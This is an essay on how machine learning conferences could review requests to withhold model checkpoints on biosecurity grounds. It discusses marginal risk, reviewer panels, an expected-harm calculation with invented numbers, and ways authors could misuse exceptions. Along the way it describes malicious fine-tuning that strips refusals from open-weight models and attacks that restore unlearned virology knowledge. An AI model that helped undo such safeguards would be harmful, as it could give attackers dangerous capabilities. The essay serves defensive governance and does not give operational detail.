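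The experts in 2012 also had advantages that a program committee lacks. They met in closed sessions, heard from security officials and could question the authors about unpublished data, yet they split 12 to 6 on what one paper showed. Many reviewers at a machine learning conference would know nothing about virology.

In both the bird flu and AlphaFold 3 cases, people asked what an attacker could already get elsewhere. The WHO participants noted that the methods were familiar, and DeepMind compared its model with existing tools. The same comparison would weaken the virology team's request, because the team started from an open-weight model and anyone can still download the original with its knowledge of viruses intact.

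## How a venue could judge a hazard exception

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML has published criteria for a hazard exception, which is permission to withhold an artifact because releasing it could cause serious harm. A conference could judge most requests by asking four questions in this order:

1. What could someone do with this checkpoint that they could not do with models already public?
2. How severe would the harm be, and how likely is it?
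3. Does the hazard lie in the checkpoint or in another artifact?
4. Would narrower access be enough?

The order saves work because if a checkpoint adds nothing to what people can already download, nobody has to estimate how many people an engineered virus might kill.

### What the checkpoint adds to public models

Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk to society from open models compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that an earlier policy brief had recommended this approach. Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat and the attacker's resources, then describes the risk that exists without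 open models and the existing defenses. Next, the analyst presents evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six by itself showed an increase in risk, but not that the studies were wrong. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. Open image models considerably increased the risk of sexual images made without consent, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and some had done so.

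Such verdicts quickly become outdated. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026), Anthropic held its Mythos Preview model back from general release in 2026 while about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The 2024 analysis is therefore no longer a reliable basis for judging an open model with similar abilities.

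Marginal risk has since become a central concept in many developers' analyses, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Some developers use it to compare their models with competitors', which Kapoor and colleagues did not propose. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks made this comparison. A company that does so might relax its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

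Williams and colleagues object that a company seldom knows enough about a rival's model to make this comparison, and that small increases in risk can add up without anyone noticing. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects to judging each open-weight release against the previous one, calling it a "slippery slope". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for letting its risk tolerance depend on what other companies do.

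Authors who want to withhold a checkpoint have the opposite incentive, because it looks more dangerous when compared with older, weaker models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists the lack of a shared baseline as a problem.

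A conference should therefore choose the baseline itself. The current baseline suits a single checkpoint better, because withholding that checkpoint doesn't affect the models people already have. Authors should also report a comparison with the older baseline, so the conference can see whether its decisions add up to something it would not have approved all at once.

Equal test scores don't fully settle the matter. Thinking Machines Lab explained the release of its Inkling model in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The lab called a finding of no new dangerous capability important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling made existing capabilities easier to use, for instance because people could customize it.

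### Severity, source and access

If the checkpoint does add something, the conference has to consider who might use it and what they could do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, estimates harm from four factors: the setting where the model is used, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. The framework recommends more cautious limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. It also notes that the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which keeps out many would-be attackers. A model with 7 billion weights lacks that protection, though it is also less capable.

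A score on a biology test is weak evidence of any of this. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focuses on the gap between such measurements and estimates of real danger. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. An exception request should therefore describe what a particular kind of person could do with the recovered knowledge and explain how the test results support that description.

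The hazard may lie in materials other than the weights. To make models unlearn biology, Li and colleagues used 24,453 documents, which they share only with people who register. They published the unlearned models without that restriction. A conference could sensibly do the same by granting an exception for the documents while still requiring the checkpoint. Attack prompts, training data and the model's answers to dangerous questions may need the same exception.

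When the checkpoint itself is the hazard, authors should have to explain why each wider form of access would be too dangerous before the venue allows a narrower one. It is hard to justify letting nobody outside the team test the model. The team's own staff already have it, so the question is whether two or three carefully chosen outsiders would add much danger.

### Five cases

The invented virology team is the easiest case because anyone can still download its base model. The conference should refuse the exception unless the defended model could become more dangerous than the original. This could happen if, during the team's training, it learned something from hazardous texts that aren't publicly available. Testers can check by fine-tuning both models in the same way. If the defended model never does better than the original on virology, releasing it adds no measurable danger.

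Now suppose a company applies the same method to a private base model that contains more virology knowledge than any public one. An attacker who broke this defense would gain a new capability, so this is the strongest of the five cases for an exception. The conference could keep the weights from the public and have a few outsiders test them in confidence. It should also reconsider the decision within about a year. In 2025 *Deep Ignorance* put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a capability that is new today may soon be common. This is uncomfortable because the exception would end only when the knowledge had become available elsewhere. Williams and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual increase.

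The *Deep Ignorance* release is a real example of models trained on filtered data. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, without documents that seemed to concern dual-use biology. The stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

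The team released these models, along with an unfiltered one for comparison. It justified the release partly by noting that its models were less capable than other open-weight models, which is an argument from marginal risk. But "in an abundance of caution", it withheld the collection of documents that its filters had caught.

Withholding the documents was reasonable, because the team suspected that good training data might be an attacker's main bottleneck. It cited a cost of more than $200,000 for the data and tests behind the WMDP benchmark, which it described as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. But the team also published its filtering code, and most of the text came from a known public collection, so withholding the documents probably only delays an attacker.

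The filtered models lacked knowledge of the material, but they could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. None of the defenses in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. This matters little for a weak model, but a much more capable one might be dangerous if used by someone with the right documents, even if it was never trained on them. Data filtering alone should therefore not decide a request either way.

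Some researchers produce a dangerous model as a by-product when they remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do without them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release and trained copies to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The modified model refused almost nothing, but it did worse on nearly every internal biology test than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. It was generally the best of the open models tested, sometimes by small margins.

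Wallace and colleagues published their results and a general description of the training but did not release the modified weights. Readers lose little from an exception for such weights, since they can download gpt-oss and attack it themselves. How much the exception protects the public depends on how much the attack costs. Withholding weights from a million-dollar training run keeps them from most people, who couldn't afford to make their own. But a 1,000-step attack on the virology model would cost about $3 in rented computing, so an attacker who had the defended checkpoint could repeat it.

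Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not the other open models they compared it with, and acknowledged that they were therefore underestimating what the others could do. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was. Such an error errs toward caution when a company is deciding whether to publish a model, but a conference should watch for it when authors ask to withhold one, because it would strengthen their request.

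Biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of text, are the hardest case. So far, developers have often assessed the danger themselves. *Protein Set Transformer* rates the biosecurity risk of its virus-trained model as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that its models pose less risk than some others because they produce numerical descriptions of sequences and were not designed to write new ones.

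Both are fair points about the models as released, but neither shows what someone could do by training the models further. A small share of the training data is also not very reassuring by itself, because the *Deep Ignorance* team suspects that precise scientific knowledge in language models comes from a small subset of the training documents. The same might be true of sequences.

Trump and colleagues argue that evaluators should consider what such a model could gain from additional data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses missing from its training data. A conference should ask for similar results and have biologists interpret them. If the biologists can't agree in time, gated access is the safer temporary choice.

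### The safe model that is too dangerous to release

Authors who claim to have removed hazardous knowledge and then ask for a hazard exception seem to contradict themselves. The argument against them goes like this:

1. If the hazardous knowledge is truly gone, and no attacker can restore it using the checkpoint, then the checkpoint gives attackers nothing dangerous.
2. A checkpoint that gives attackers nothing dangerous is safe to release.
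3. The authors believe that this checkpoint is too dangerous to release.
4. Therefore, the authors do not believe that the knowledge is truly gone.

Few people would dispute the second step. Even Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", though his company, Anthropic, is known for warning about dangerous ones. The conclusion follows from the premises, so authors have to accept it or explain which premise fails.

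They could accept it and reply that they are only uncertain. A team that is 95% sure its defense works has good grounds for thinking the knowledge is gone, but does not fully believe it. This position is respectable if the team expresses the same doubt in the paper. If the team writes in the abstract that fine-tuning will not restore the knowledge, but puts the chance of failure at 5% in the exception request, it needs to change one of the two.

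A related reply is that even a very unlikely failure could be catastrophic. If a mistake might cost a million lives, 95% confidence isn't enough, and perhaps 99.9% isn't either. But this reply works only if releasing the checkpoint would make the catastrophe more likely than it already is. The virology team can't make this argument while its base model is available to everyone.

The third reply is that other capabilities remain. A model stripped of its virology knowledge may still be very good at breaking into computers. The first premise then fails, because removing one kind of knowledge doesn't make the model harmless. This reply casts no doubt on the defense, and it may well be true of a capable private model. The authors would have to name the remaining capability and show that public models don't already provide it. They would also have no reason to keep the model from a virologist who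 agreed to test it on secure computers.

Authors could also point to attackers outside their threat model. The first premise covers any attacker, while a paper may claim only that its model resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The two are consistent, but this defense makes the paper's claim less valuable. *Deep Ignorance* observes that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run more, and that a few thousand more cost very little. If a paper's attack budget excludes most real attackers, the paper should state that budget next to its claim.

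The argument therefore doesn't prove that a withheld defense is broken. A conference can still use it by requiring authors to choose a reply to it on the request form, then checking that the paper is consistent with that reply.

### A calculation with invented numbers

*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. For the release of a checkpoint, a simple version is

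$$\text{expected added harm} = p \times q \times H$$

where p is the chance that someone can break the defense, q is the chance that this would lead to a catastrophe that would not have happened without the checkpoint, and H is the number of deaths in that catastrophe.

Every number in this example is invented. A company with a private base model is 95% sure of its defense, so p is 0.05. It puts q at 1 in 10,000 and H at one million. Public release would then cause

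$$0.05 \times 0.0001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 5 \text{ expected deaths.}$$

So the company can be confident in its defense and still have a reason not to publish the weights.

Secrecy can also do harm. Suppose that if the defense is faulty and nobody finds out, there is a 10% chance that another company relies on the method to publish a more capable model, for which q is 1 in 1,000. That adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, which is again 5 expected deaths. Suppose also that outsiders would find a fault in time in 90% of cases with a public checkpoint and 80% with gated access. Finally, assume a gated checkpoint has a 1% chance of leaking.

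| Decision | Expected deaths from the checkpoint | Expected deaths from relying on a faulty method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Gated access | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| No outside access | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Gated access is clearly best with these numbers. But if the base model is public, q might be 1 in 100 million, because an attacker could use the original instead. Public release would then cause about 0.5 expected deaths in total and gated access about 1, so publishing the checkpoint would be better.

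Nobody knows the real value of q, and the expected harm from the checkpoint is proportional to it. Williams and colleagues explain that a model's absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting with the risk that exists without language models, based on historical frequencies and expert opinion, then estimating what the models add. A conference shouldn't accept or reject a paper because a total came out at 1.05. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree. If the authors and the judges both accept a 5% chance of failure, they can stop arguing about the defense and discuss what an attacker would gain.

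### Who could judge a request

No venue seems to have compared different judges for such requests, so the entries in this table are estimates:

| Judge | Expertise | Time | Conflicts of interest | Confidentiality | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's reviewers | Good on machine learning, usually poor on biology | A few weeks, shared with other papers | Some may work for competitors | Different people handle each paper, so many see sensitive material | Volunteers may have little legal protection |
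| Ethics reviewers | Good on research ethics, uneven on technical hazards | Less than the reviewers, since they join later | Probably fewer, since they don't judge the science | Similar to reviewers | Similar to reviewers |
| A standing panel shared by venues | Can combine machine learning, security and biology | Can work all year | Members will know many of the applicants | A few people with lasting agreements | Venues could insure members |
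| An outside institute | Often the best at testing dangerous models | Weeks or months, if it has staff available | May depend on companies or take part in the research | May have secure facilities | A contract can assign it |

At USENIX Security, reviewers decide whether a reason for withholding an artifact is good enough. This is reasonable for licensing problems and confidentiality agreements, which a careful reader can assess without special training, but it is a poor way to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus.

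Conflict rules for reviewers also weren't written for judging hazard exceptions. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) treats a shared employer in the last three years as a conflict, along with recent co-authorship, family ties and a doctoral supervisor's relationship with a student. These rules mainly catch people who might favor the authors. A reviewer at a rival company has no automatic conflict, although NeurIPS lets people declare other kinds of conflict. Such a reviewer could learn a lot from a private model's weights and might have a commercial reason to insist on their release.

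Ethics reviewers are used to weighing harms, but they can only advise, and few will have the equipment to test a checkpoint.

A standing panel seems like the best body to decide. Requests should be rare enough for several conferences to share a panel, and its members could learn from earlier cases. It would need to include more than prominent AI researchers. Trump and colleagues point out that the relevant biological expertise is spread across hospitals, public health laboratories, universities and companies that make DNA, and they want qualified institutions outside the developer's own country to take part.

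The panel would also need someone to run tests, which outside institutes already do for companies. Thinking Machines Lab gave four organizations early access to Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, tested it for dangerous capabilities related to weapons and cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks. But institutes can have conflicts of interest. Most of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, so the institute could not credibly judge a request about that paper. A company's internal committee is even less suitable, because a conference needs someone independent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning tests, and that review may help OpenAI decide what to release.

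It is probably most practical for an institute to test the model and for the panel to decide on the exception. The institute could also store the weights, so that the conference never has a copy that could leak. The institute and the conference should agree in advance who pays if a checkpoint leaks or an approved release causes harm. They will need legal advice on this, and volunteers would be wise to ask for it before joining the panel.

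A conference could also test the panel's judgment by occasionally including a made-up request with a bad argument. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar test, in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which the researchers had falsified along with the reasons for them.

### From request to appeal

Authors should request an exception by the submission deadline, as USENIX Security required in 2026, and preferably earlier, because Trump and colleagues expect biological assessments to take weeks or months. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues consider that period useful for software but a poor guide for biology. If the panel worked all year, a team could apply as soon as it realized it had a problem.

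In the request, the authors would list each artifact they want to withhold and answer the four questions for each. They would also name the attackers they fear, state which reply to the "safe but too dangerous" argument they rely on, and disclose any commercial interest in secrecy. They would still have to release everything that isn't hazardous with the paper.

The authors would give the institute the checkpoint, its hash and their attack results as evidence. The institute would run the same attacks on the defended model and on the strongest comparable public models, with the same tools and budget. It would then add a few attacks of its own. The paper's reviewers would see a summary but not the weights.

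The panel could refuse the request, approve gated access, or limit access to the institute's testers. It should give written reasons and record any dissent. After a refusal, the authors could release the artifact, narrow the claim, or withdraw the paper. The conference should never force them to publish a checkpoint, because the panel might be wrong.

Readers also need to know what happened. For the company with the private base model, the conference could publish this notice next to the paper:

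> The defended checkpoint and the virology texts are withheld because the base model contains more virology knowledge than any public model, and the authors cannot rule out that more than 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would recover it. An outside institute ran 40 attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and none raised the virology score above 30%. The company has a commercial interest because it sells access to the base model. Researchers may apply to the institute for access to the withheld materials. The next review is in December 2027.

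With the notice, readers can judge how far to trust the claim without an attacker learning how to break the model. Trump and colleagues want similar openness when a developer delays the release of a biological model. They suggest a written account at the start, giving the reason for the delay, the evidence needed to end it and who will decide. They also want the delay to end with an event outsiders can observe, such as a completed audit.

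An exception should expire after a year unless the authors renew it. Thinking Machines Lab expects that a model held back today may become less risky as circumstances change. Expiry should lead to a new assessment, not automatic publication. If the panel decides that the hazard has passed and the authors still won't release the checkpoint, the conference could add this to the notice and require a narrower claim.

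Authors should be able to appeal to panel members who didn't make the original decision. Researchers the institute turned away need a way to appeal too. Anyone should be able to ask for an early review if a new public model changes the comparison or someone finds a new attack.

### How authors could misuse an exception

A team that suspects its defense is weak has an obvious reason to call its checkpoint dangerous. Under this procedure, a hazard exception would be a bad way to hide a broken defense, because the request would lead to an independent test and a public summary of the result. Hiding one would be much easier if the panel judged requests from a written explanation alone.

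Authors could also choose a dangerous subject so that they qualify for the exception. A method that removes any kind of knowledge could be demonstrated on chess openings, but a team that demonstrates it only on virology can ask to keep everything private. The conference could require such a team to also apply the method to a harmless subject and publish the resulting checkpoint.

Commercial motives are harder to detect because they often exist alongside real hazards. Trump and colleagues warn that a pause before release can become "a moat, a liability shield", or a way to make important decisions out of public view. The AlphaFold 3 dispute showed how hard it is for readers to separate safety reasons from business reasons once a journal has mentioned both. A conference can look for behavior that is inconsistent with the claimed hazard. The panel should ask whether the company sells access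 to the same model without checking who its customers are, whether it has published a similar model, and whether its advertising describes the model as safe. A company that answers yes to any of these might still deserve an exception, but it would have to explain the inconsistency.

If the reason for withholding code or a model is commercial, the authors should say so and narrow their claim. Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, and a conference may still want the paper. But authors shouldn't label a trade secret as a biosecurity measure, partly because readers will then take the next real warning less seriously.

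A misleading request should have consequences. The conference could withdraw the paper if the authors concealed test results or gave the institute a different model from the one in the paper. The hash would show whether the models differ. For honest mistakes, a corrected notice should be enough.

The conference should also publish yearly totals of requests, approvals, renewals and refusals, and of how many outside researchers applied for access and how many got it. If the panel approved nearly everything, or the institute turned away nearly everyone, other researchers could see it and complain. The totals would be small at first, perhaps a handful of papers, so some authors might worry that readers could identify a refused request. Reporting refusals only as a combined figure for all participating conferences would reduce that risk.
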